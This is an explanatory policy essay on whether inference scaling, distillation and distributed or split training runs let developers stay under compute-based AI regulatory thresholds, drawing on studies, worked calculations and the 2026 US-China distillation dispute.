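A developer can use inference to get around a training threshold only if inference is a good substitute for training. Researchers have tested this since 2021, first on board games and then on language models. Most of them wanted to know how best to use a computing budget, not how to meet a legal limit.

### How extra inference improves answers

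A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, however hard the question is. A reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps therefore does more arithmetic before it answers, and it can build on its earlier results. Reinforcement learning makes long reasoning more useful by rewarding models that detect their mistakes and try another approach. Accuracy often rises by a similar number of percentage points each time inference compute grows tenfold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives this pattern from a mathematical model of problem solving.

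Developers can also run a model many times on the same question and keep one answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer, and 300 give 95%. The correct answer still has to be identified. A program can do this if it can test each attempt, and otherwise a second model can score them. Taking the most common answer is simpler, but it fails when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

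A scoring model, or verifier, can also judge unfinished work. The computer generates several possible first steps, keeps those with the best scores, continues from them and repeats the process, so it uses less compute on attempts that are unlikely to succeed. Game programs work in a similar way. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055 when it played its network's first choice of move without searching (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). A lead of 400 Elo points means about ten wins for every loss.

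Several copies of a model can also work as a team, where one divides up a task and others do the parts, run code and check the results. In *The Inference Gap*, a poster for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Caparelli Piochi notes that one such task can take hundreds of calls to a model and argues that total inference compute can far exceed training compute. That could be true of all tasks combined, but it is very unlikely for a single task. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10¹⁹ operations to process 100 million tokens, so it would take a million such tasks to reach 10²⁵ operations.

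### Board games and the first estimates

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 neural networks with the AlphaZero method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 versions during training. Each version played 1,024 games against each of the others. He then varied the number of positions that selected versions could search before each move, from 1 to 512.

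On the 9×9 board, a program with a tenth of the training compute needed about 15 times as much search to reach the same rating. The relation was linear on logarithmic scales, as in the Cobb–Douglas function, with a/b at about 1.2. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. He suggests that search can substitute efficiently for training because it has to solve only the position on the board, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position.

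The trade-off had limits, however, because a program cannot search fewer than one position and each network's rating eventually levelled off as its search grew. Hex is also an easy case, since the program has the exact rules and every game has a clear winner. Jones's largest training runs used about 10¹⁷ operations, a hundred-millionth of the EU threshold.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) collected results for five techniques, including tree search, repeated sampling and step-by-step reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, their rule of thumb was that each technique could cut either training or inference compute about tenfold by increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. For AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, sampling about 32 times as many answers made up for a tenfold cut in training compute. They thought that combining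 techniques might save a factor of 100 or even 1,000, but no more, because many techniques achieve their gains in the same way.

### A small model against one fourteen times larger

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test with language models. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. They trained one version of the model to revise its own answers and another to score each step of a solution. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty, by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts, and chose the best method for each level. This took as little as a quarter of the compute needed to sample answers and keep the one with the best score.

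They then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered without extra inference. To make the comparison fair, they gave both the same total compute. Let X be the small model's training compute, Y its normal inference compute over its lifetime, and M the ratio of the two models' sizes. The larger model uses M(X + Y), so the small model can multiply its inference by a factor k such that

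X + kY = M(X + Y), or k = M + (M − 1) × X/Y

Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, so X/Y is three times the ratio of training tokens to answer tokens. k is about 258 if a model generates 0.16 answer tokens over its lifetime for each training token, about 63 if it generates 0.79, and about 16 if it generates 22.

With the larger allowances, the small model usually did better than the large one on easy and medium problems. On hard problems, or when the models had to write many answers, the large model usually won. Extra inference barely helped on the hardest problems. Snell and colleagues conclude that training and inference compute are not "1-to-1 'exchangeable'".

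This result is easy to overstate because the larger model got no extra inference and the comparison left out the compute used for the 2,048 attempts that measured each problem's difficulty. But the test also kept total compute the same, which is too strict for a developer facing a cap. Such a developer might accept using much more inference compute to stay under the training threshold.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

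Caparelli Piochi points out that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, roughly a third of the EU threshold. This is weaker evidence than it seems that inference compute can replace training compute, because o1 also used long reasoning and OpenAI has not published o1's training compute. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a Chinese model with only 4 billion parameters that performed on par with OpenAI's o3-mini when it repeatedly combined its own attempts.

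In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested inference more systematically. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with far larger inference budgets than usual. When a model's working text grew too long, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per task. In half the runs a grader told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half the grader only confirmed that the answer had been saved.

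| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 expert mathematics problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (86 command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 software tasks) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
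| HealthBench (100 medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains depend on how far each budget grew. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose 12 points with a 78-fold increase in budget, or about 6 points per tenfold increase. TerminalBench scores rose only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by little more than a third, so the rate was about 9 points per tenfold increase. HealthBench scores barely improved with over 600 times the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

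Newer models could solve more tasks on every benchmark that McFadyen and colleagues analysed this way, and they usually scored higher with large inference budgets. Better training thus seems to increase what a model can do with inference compute, so a cap on training might limit that too. The experiment cannot show how much inference compute would replace a given amount of training compute, because the two companies do not publish these models' training compute.

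Ruiloba Portilla estimated the trade-off between training and inference compute in August 2026, using public test results and estimates of training compute. He compared how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The best models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, apparently for the whole test, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as a factor of 25 (1.4 orders of magnitude), but his token counts differ by a factor of about 14.

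That comparison mixes models from different companies and years, so some of the gap may come from better training methods. Ruiloba Portilla also made a cleaner comparison between two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model had about nine times the training compute and scored higher at every inference budget. It gained about five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one on a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service agents. He suggests that extra inference helps small models most on tasks already within their reach.

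### A tenth of the training compute, worked through

These rates make it possible to estimate when a smaller training run stops saving compute. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has 100 billion active parameters and writes 1,000 tokens per answer. Each answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. A second model, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, uses the same compute per token but needs 14 times as many tokens to do as well. Each of its answers takes 2.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 2.6 × 10¹⁵ more. The smaller training run saved 9 × 10²⁴ operations, so the saving is gone after

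9 × 10²⁴ / 2.6 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3.5 billion answers.

| Source of the rate | Extra inference for a tenth of the training | Answers before the saving is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts | 14 times | 3.5 billion |
| Jones's Hex programs | 15 times | 3.2 billion |
| Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate | 25 times | 1.9 billion |
| AlphaCode's repeated sampling | 32 times | 1.5 billion |

A service with 300 million users each asking one question a day would use up 3.5 billion answers in 12 days, while a research team asking 10,000 questions a day would take more than 900 years. Getting around a threshold with heavy inference therefore takes a lot of compute for a popular chatbot, but little for somebody with a few important problems.

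The example assumes that both models use the same compute per token. If the second model had a third as many active parameters, each answer would use less compute and the saving would last for about 12 billion answers. The saving in money could run out sooner because, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues explain, chips usually do less useful arithmetic per second during inference than during training.

Companies with many users have a commercial reason to train a small model on far more text than would be efficient for training alone, because a small model is cheaper to run. A training cap encourages the opposite. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models' active size has been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that makes the best use of their training compute. A popular model with unusually little training and very long answers would therefore be some evidence that a threshold had influenced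 its design. The same design would not be evidence in a tool for a few specialists, where it might be the cheapest choice anyway.

### Where the trade-off stops

Extra inference compute helps most when a computer can easily check the answer. For such tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a million times more inference compute might replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. Without a reliable check, a model may find the right answer and then abandon it. In Snell and colleagues' experiment, simple repeated revision turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones.

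The same problem appears in McFadyen and colleagues' results. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they were not. Even the lower figure relies on lenient scoring, which counts a question as solved if any submitted answer was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

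Success at hacking is unusually easy to check, because an attack either gets into a computer or fails. McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier tests in which ten models tried 71 hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at that limit. A training threshold may therefore be a poorer guide to a model's hacking ability than to its skill at giving medical advice.

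On other problems, the gains flatten. A model that lacks a necessary fact or method can make thousands of attempts without getting a correct answer. According to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*, the trade-off is often useful over a few orders of magnitude, after which returns diminish. That range may widen as developers find better methods. Ruiloba Portilla finds that on some benchmarks, newer models keep improving up to larger token budgets than older models did, although returns diminished in every period he studied.

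The cost of inference also recurs with every answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that this burden may not last, because the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running one set of benchmarks at a given score fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though his estimate ranges from 27 to 32,000 depending on the method. A developer under a cap could wait for prices to fall, but competitors without a cap would benefit from cheaper inference too.

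### Ord's argument about thresholds

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that inference scaling may undermine rules based on training compute, because a user who uses enough inference compute might make a model below the threshold perform like one above it. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute to match one trained with 10²⁷. A user might do this only for a few important tasks, such as finding information about biological weapons.

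Ord assumes that ten times more inference is worth 3 to 10 times more pretraining, a range he took from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson in his original essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought). He accepts that performance often stops improving after inference grows by a few orders of magnitude, but he expects companies to keep raising that limit. He notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute on a task than the company's smallest reasoning model. He would still keep the training compute thresholds, because models with a lot of training can use extra inference too and are likely to remain the most capable.

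Ruiloba Portilla concludes that his data weaken this argument and that training thresholds "remain a viable governance instrument". He and Ord largely agree on how much inference is needed to replace training. Making up for a thousandfold cut in training would take about 16,000 times more inference at Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate, and about 3,000 times more at the rate his token counts imply. Ord's figure of 10,000 lies between these. The two disagree about whether one model can keep improving as inference increases that much. The evidence supports Ruiloba Portilla for most tasks, but Ord's example is plausible where a computer can check the answers. Ruiloba Portilla did not study repeated sampling with selection, the method that works best on such tasks.

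If extra inference compute can replace a tenfold increase in training compute, a model trained just under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP could perform some tasks as well as one trained with 10²⁵. Ruiloba Portilla recommends taking this possible jump into account. Regulators could do so by setting a lower ceiling, but that would also restrict models whose users never intended to run them with extra inference compute.

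### Gains that do not come from the base model

Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) treat inference as one kind of "non-model gain", an improvement that does not depend on a better base model. A "systems gain" comes from the tools and software around a model. For example, Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. An "asset gain" comes from something the developer lacks, such as a government's classified data on dangerous pathogens.

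Goemans and colleagues argue that developers cannot find all these improvements when they test a model before release. Once someone has worked out how to build a powerful system around a model, the method can spread freely, even if the model stays secret. The researchers would therefore add oversight of companies, finished systems, AI agents and cloud computing to the existing rules for models.

One objection is that the base model still limits what any system built around it can do. Many of the best-known successes, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this, but reply that gains from outside the model let more people reach dangerous abilities, even if the most advanced abilities still require a leading model. Their position paper does not measure the size of the combined gains.

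### Inference inside training

Ord distinguishes inference in deployment, when a model answers users, from inference during training. In the second case, a developer has a model reason at length to produce good answers, then trains a new model on them so that it can give similar answers with less reasoning.

AlphaGo Zero improved by repeating this process. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself with search, and the network then trained to predict the moves that search chose. The improved network made the next round of search stronger. After 40 days and 29 million games, the network could play at a professional level without search.

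Ord thinks a similar loop could speed up progress in language models, but he noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had visibly made one work for these models. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe such a loop in his data either. He considers this argument harder to dismiss than the one about deployment, because smaller models and falling inference costs make it cheaper to generate training examples.

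Where regulators count synthetic data, as they do in the EU, inference during training is much less useful to a developer trying to stay under a threshold. The compute involved can be large. Ord reports that xAI used about 10²⁶ FLOP on post-training for Grok 4, roughly as much as on pretraining. The risk that developers will use this method to stay under a threshold is greater when the rules are narrower. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* warns that regulatory counts often leave out synthetic data and reasoning training, although pretraining no longer makes up the 90% to 99% of training compute that it once did.

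Ord worries mainly that this kind of inference could be kept secret. The EU's duties apply when a company puts a model on the market, so a company could greatly improve a model in its own laboratory before regulators or the public learned of it.

### Proposals to count inference

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommend that regulators consider inference when they apply thresholds. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, and that in mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times that amount reduces it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. At the first rate, a regulator could treat a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 1,000 times the efficient amount of inference as if it had been trained with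 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above both the European and American thresholds.

Training compute is largely fixed by the time a developer releases a model, but each user can choose how much inference compute to use. If a law counted the total across all users, that total would depend more on the model's popularity than on its ability. If it counted the most compute that a single answer can use, a user could still ask the same question a thousand times and pick the best reply. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that their exchange rates come from experiments not designed to measure them.

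Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a formula instead:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b determine how much each kind of compute counts. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.7, roughly Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate, and the regulator uses base-10 logarithms and counts inference per answer. A model with 10²⁶ FLOP of training and 10¹⁴ per answer scores 35.8. One with 10²⁴ and 10¹⁷ scores 35.9. The scores are correctly close, since the second model may be about as capable as the first.

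The formula is weak because it lets inference compute replace training compute without limit. A model with only 10²² FLOP of training and 10¹⁷ per answer would score 33.9, slightly more than a model with 10²⁴ and 10¹⁴. But the model with less training might fail on a hard problem however long it reasoned. No single pair of weights would suit both hacking and medical advice, and a regulator would have to revise the weights as methods improved. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call the measure imperfect.

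Ord suggests adding a second, lower training threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. Regulators would then not need to measure inference. The lower threshold would also cover many more models, since training for long reasoning has become common, and Ord worries that it would make a clear rule less clear.

Other proposals would account for inference compute in testing instead of adding it to the total. Caparelli Piochi wants developers to declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call and to test for dangerous abilities at that budget. Developers of openly published models could only recommend a budget, because anyone can run those models differently. Testing at a per-call limit also gives little information about an agent that makes hundreds of calls. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a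 range of budgets, which would show whether a model was still improving when the test ended. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to account for inference in their assessments, but that requirement would normally not apply to a model below the training threshold.

Regulators could also ask cloud companies to look for unusually heavy inference. Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse would always stand out from ordinary heavy use, and see serious privacy problems in reading customers' requests. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and the ratings do not cover people who run open models on their own hardware.

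## Distillation and split training runs

Heavy inference keeps a model's training total low but increases the compute needed for every answer. Distillation avoids that increase, because a student model uses no more compute per answer than any other model of its size. But the student needs a stronger teacher, which itself took compute to train. Whether a distilled model crosses a threshold therefore depends on how much of the teacher's training compute the rule adds to the student's total. A similar question arises when developers divide one training run among several sites, periods or companies.

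### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pretraining, a model reads text and learns to give a high probability to the token that actually came next. In the classic form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training lowers the student's loss, which at one position in the text is

loss = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where p(v) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(v) is the student's. Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the", and the teacher gives "mat" 60%, "rug" 30% and "floor" 10%. If the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, the loss is about 0.94. The lowest possible loss is about 0.90, which the student reaches when its probabilities equal the teacher's. The student can learn more from each token this way than from the text alone, because the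 text shows only that the next word was "mat", while the teacher's probabilities also show that "rug" would have been reasonable.

Developers can use this method only if they can read the teacher's probabilities, usually because they own the teacher or its maker has published it. Otherwise they train the student on answers the teacher writes. In the formula, p(v) is then 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all others, so the loss is the same as in ordinary pretraining.

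Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

### DeepSeek's six students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes a well-documented case of distillation from written answers. DeepSeek's engineers had the model answer questions several times and kept only the correct answers, which gave them about 600,000 examples of reasoning. They added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens. They then used this set to train six existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, going through it two or three times. They did not use reinforcement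 learning on these models, although they expected it would have improved them.

The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved in a single attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen) | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion (Qwen) | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 8 billion (Llama) | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
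| Student, 14 billion (Qwen) | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion (Qwen) | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 70 billion (Llama) | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, with reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The last Qwen model is the most useful comparison because DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size by reinforcement learning, without a teacher's answers. That small model did much worse than the distilled one, which had learned by imitating a teacher's reasoning.

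Developers have since used distillation for longer and more complicated tasks. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a February 2026 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan. The researchers had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such teams.

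### Three ways to count the compute

The compute behind DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student has four parts. Three passes through the examples took about

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4.3 × 10⁹) × 3 ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Generating the examples took 5,000 H800 chip-hours, or at most about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP at the chip's rated 16-bit speed. The real figure was probably far lower, because chips rarely reach that speed when they generate text. Training the teacher took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The fourth part is the student's own pretraining. Alibaba had pretrained the Qwen model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took another 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

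A rule could count only the compute used to train the student, including its pretraining. It could also count the compute used to generate the examples, or count both that and the compute used to train the teacher. The table applies these three rules to DeepSeek's two largest students. The last column covers the hypothetical distilled model used earlier to compare legal definitions, whose teacher took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

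| What the rule counts | Qwen student, 32 billion | Llama student, 70 billion | Invented student |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| The same, plus generating the examples | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| The same, plus the teacher's training | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.05 × 10²⁶ |

Both DeepSeek students stay below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ under every rule, though the Llama student does so by only 2%, less than the error in these estimates. The invented student exceeds it only if the rule counts the teacher's training. Counting the examples makes little difference in any column, because generating them takes little compute compared with training. A rule that includes synthetic data but leaves out the teacher's training therefore omits most of the compute that made the student good.

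Counting the teacher's training compute in full also has problems. DeepSeek trained R1 once, but the rule would add the same 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to each of the six students, even though the smallest solved 17% of the programming problems and the largest solved 58%. It is also unclear how many earlier teachers to count. Meta has reported using its 405-billion-parameter Llama model to improve smaller ones. If those included the Llama model that DeepSeek started from, counting that teacher as well would add 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and put the student far over the EU threshold.

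### The need for a teacher

A student learns best what its examples cover. About three-quarters of DeepSeek's examples were on mathematics or programming, and only about 1% on other sciences. The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o in the mathematics competition but scored 16 points lower than GPT-4o on science questions. Its size probably explains part of the lower science score, since a small model can store fewer facts. All six students scored below their teacher on all three tests.

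Distillation requires a teacher model, which limits its usefulness for avoiding a rule. If the teacher exceeds a threshold, its developer may already have duties because of it. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a company might avoid these duties by training a teacher above the threshold, never putting it on the market, and selling only a student below the threshold. Whether this would work depends on how well regulators check reported compute and whether they look for models used only internally. The company would still have to pay for the large training run.

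Companies have a strong commercial reason to distil models even without a rule limiting training compute. According to Epoch AI, Meta distilled the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, and developers generally distil because small models are faster and cheaper to run. A distilled model below a threshold is therefore poor evidence that the threshold influenced its design.

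### The dispute over Chinese distillation

US limits on chip exports provide a better test, because they make compute scarce for Chinese developers but not for their American rivals. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of compute because they can reuse the answer to one expensive question many times. This is direct evidence of a motive, but it comes from one anonymous person. AsiaOne notes that distillation is common in other countries, so chip limits cannot be the only reason for it.

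In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of requests, probably with their government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. It also alleges that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

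China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. AsiaOne reported that Chinese officials had made a similar defence in private talks in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

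The two governments are partly arguing about different things. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. The agencies also allege that the Chinese companies bought access through resellers to get around bans on customers in China. Hiding a customer's identity is closer to misreporting than to design substitution.

It is harder to tell how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

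The quantities in the advisory are compatible with either view. A few billion tokens are tiny compared with the trillions used in pretraining, but DeepSeek's own student models improved greatly after training on 4.3 billion. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. But at $15 per million tokens, 4.3 billion tokens would cost about $65,000. If the allegation is true, the large cost missing from DeepSeek's figure is what American companies spent to develop the teacher models.

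Some details of the accusation are weak. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. Both were released in the second half of 2025, months after the original R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes an experiment in which a model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the mathematics competition through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, without imitating worked examples. The model's pretraining data may have included text written by other models, but that would not explain an improvement during reinforcement learning.

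Recent evidence from Z.AI supports both sides. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter said this was partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. If so, access to a teacher model mattered a good deal. But in the same month Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large.

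### Other ways to reuse earlier training

Besides heavy inference, Pistillo and Villalobos examine three ways of reusing earlier training and suggest how regulators could respond to each.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Training an existing model further | No general estimate | Count the extra training once it exceeds 15% of the original |
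| Distillation and similar reuse | Up to 10 times | Cover every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for students |
| Expanding a small trained model into a larger one | 20% to 76% | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth for expanded models |

The 15% figure comes from research on pretraining, in which about 14.4% more compute lowered the loss by 2%, just enough to distinguish from chance. It was meant to exempt the many small adjustments that users make to published models. But developers can gain far more from reinforcement learning than the pretraining figures suggest. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into R1, about 5% of the amount used to train V3, and the score in the mathematics competition rose from 39% to 80%. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 also took less than 10% of the pretraining compute. A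 rule that ignored anything below 15% could miss such improvements. It would also create a second threshold to stay under, because a developer could pretrain a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and add another 14% without officially reaching 10²⁶.

The estimate of a tenfold saving from distillation is probably too high for most cases. Some of the evidence compares student models with larger teacher models that remained more capable. In an experiment that compared models of equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than models trained without a teacher, a 2.5-fold saving. The figure also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

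The two proposals for distilled models would cover different students. A rule that covered only students whose teachers exceeded the EU threshold would exempt DeepSeek's students, because R1 took about a third of that amount to train. If the EU lowered its threshold tenfold for students, to 10²⁴, DeepSeek's two largest students would exceed it. Either proposal would cover the invented student in the EU. In the United States, where the lower threshold would be 10²⁵, only the rule based on the teacher would cover it.

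In expansion, a more modest technique, developers copy a small model's parameters into part of a larger network and then train the whole, so that the larger model does not have to learn everything again. In one experiment this halved the compute needed, and training the small model took only 1% of the total. A cumulative count would include that 1% but would still come to half the total for a model trained in the usual way.

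Epoch AI is less confident that adjusting the count can solve the problem. Developers also use compute to train reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning, and to run models that filter training data or build practice tasks. Little is known about how much each use contributes or how they affect one another, so any fixed exchange rate would be a guess. Epoch AI suggests better research on compute measures, wider testing of models, and rules for particular uses of AI or for whole organisations. Rules for organisations would reduce the incentive to distil a large internal model into a small public one, since the company would have the same duties either way.

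### Training at several sites

A developer can also leave the model and its total compute unchanged but divide the work among data centres. In the usual method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and trains on different text. After every step, the groups combine their updates so that all the copies stay identical. This requires very fast connections, and one slow or broken group can delay the rest.

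DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces communication between the groups of chips in a split training run. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups exchange results. Suppose three groups start with a parameter at 1.00 and finish a round with it at 1.02, 1.06 and 1.10. The average change is +0.06. DiLoCo uses this change, together with the direction of the changes in earlier rounds, to set the parameter for the next round. This works better than averaging the copies. If the groups communicate every 100 steps instead of every step, they exchange about a hundredth as much data.

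Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method in which groups of chips send small parts of the model at different times and continue working if one group fails. In the main experiment, eight groups trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, and its training used about a hundredth of the communication capacity. In a simulation of the failures expected among 1.2 million chips, the divided system spent 88% of its time on useful work and the ordinary one 58%, so splitting a run can save time on a very large system.

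A drawback of this method is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that less communication lowers the quality of the combined update. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies differ slightly even after an exchange, so chips spend less time waiting, but training can become unstable if the copies differ too much.

Published experiments are still small compared with frontier training. The largest model in Google's 2026 paper had 9 billion parameters, but the 5-billion-parameter model took more compute to train, about 3 × 10²² FLOP. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained across three continents in 2024, took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The EU threshold is more than 150 times higher than that. Google found that the divided method compared better with ordinary training as models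 grew. This is encouraging for larger runs, but it does not show how the method would perform at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

Splitting a run across sites does not lower the model's total training compute. If eight sites each perform 2 × 10²⁴ operations on one model, its training compute is 1.6 × 10²⁵, and a developer who reported only one site's share would be misreporting. Even without a compute rule, Google had good reasons to develop the method, including coping with hardware failures and using spare chips in distant places.

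Splitting by site matters more when a rule applies to each data centre. The policy essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from Hyperdimensional, discusses SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required data centres to identify customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. If four sites each performed a quarter of a run of 10²⁶ operations, each would handle only 2.5 × 10²⁵. The essay expressed doubt that such training would work across different kinds of chip, but Google has since done it with two kinds at small scale. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines whether distributed training could escape monitoring and recommends countermeasures such as whistleblowing and chip tracking.

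### Training by several companies or over several periods

Splitting a training run among legal entities can leave none of them bound by the law's duties. This could happen under California's law if two unrelated companies each did part of the training. The EU rule is less exposed to this problem because its duties fall on whoever puts the model on the market.

A training run split over time is easier to count. When a developer stops training and later continues from the saved parameters, the model keeps the benefit of the earlier compute, and a cumulative count such as the EU's includes that compute.

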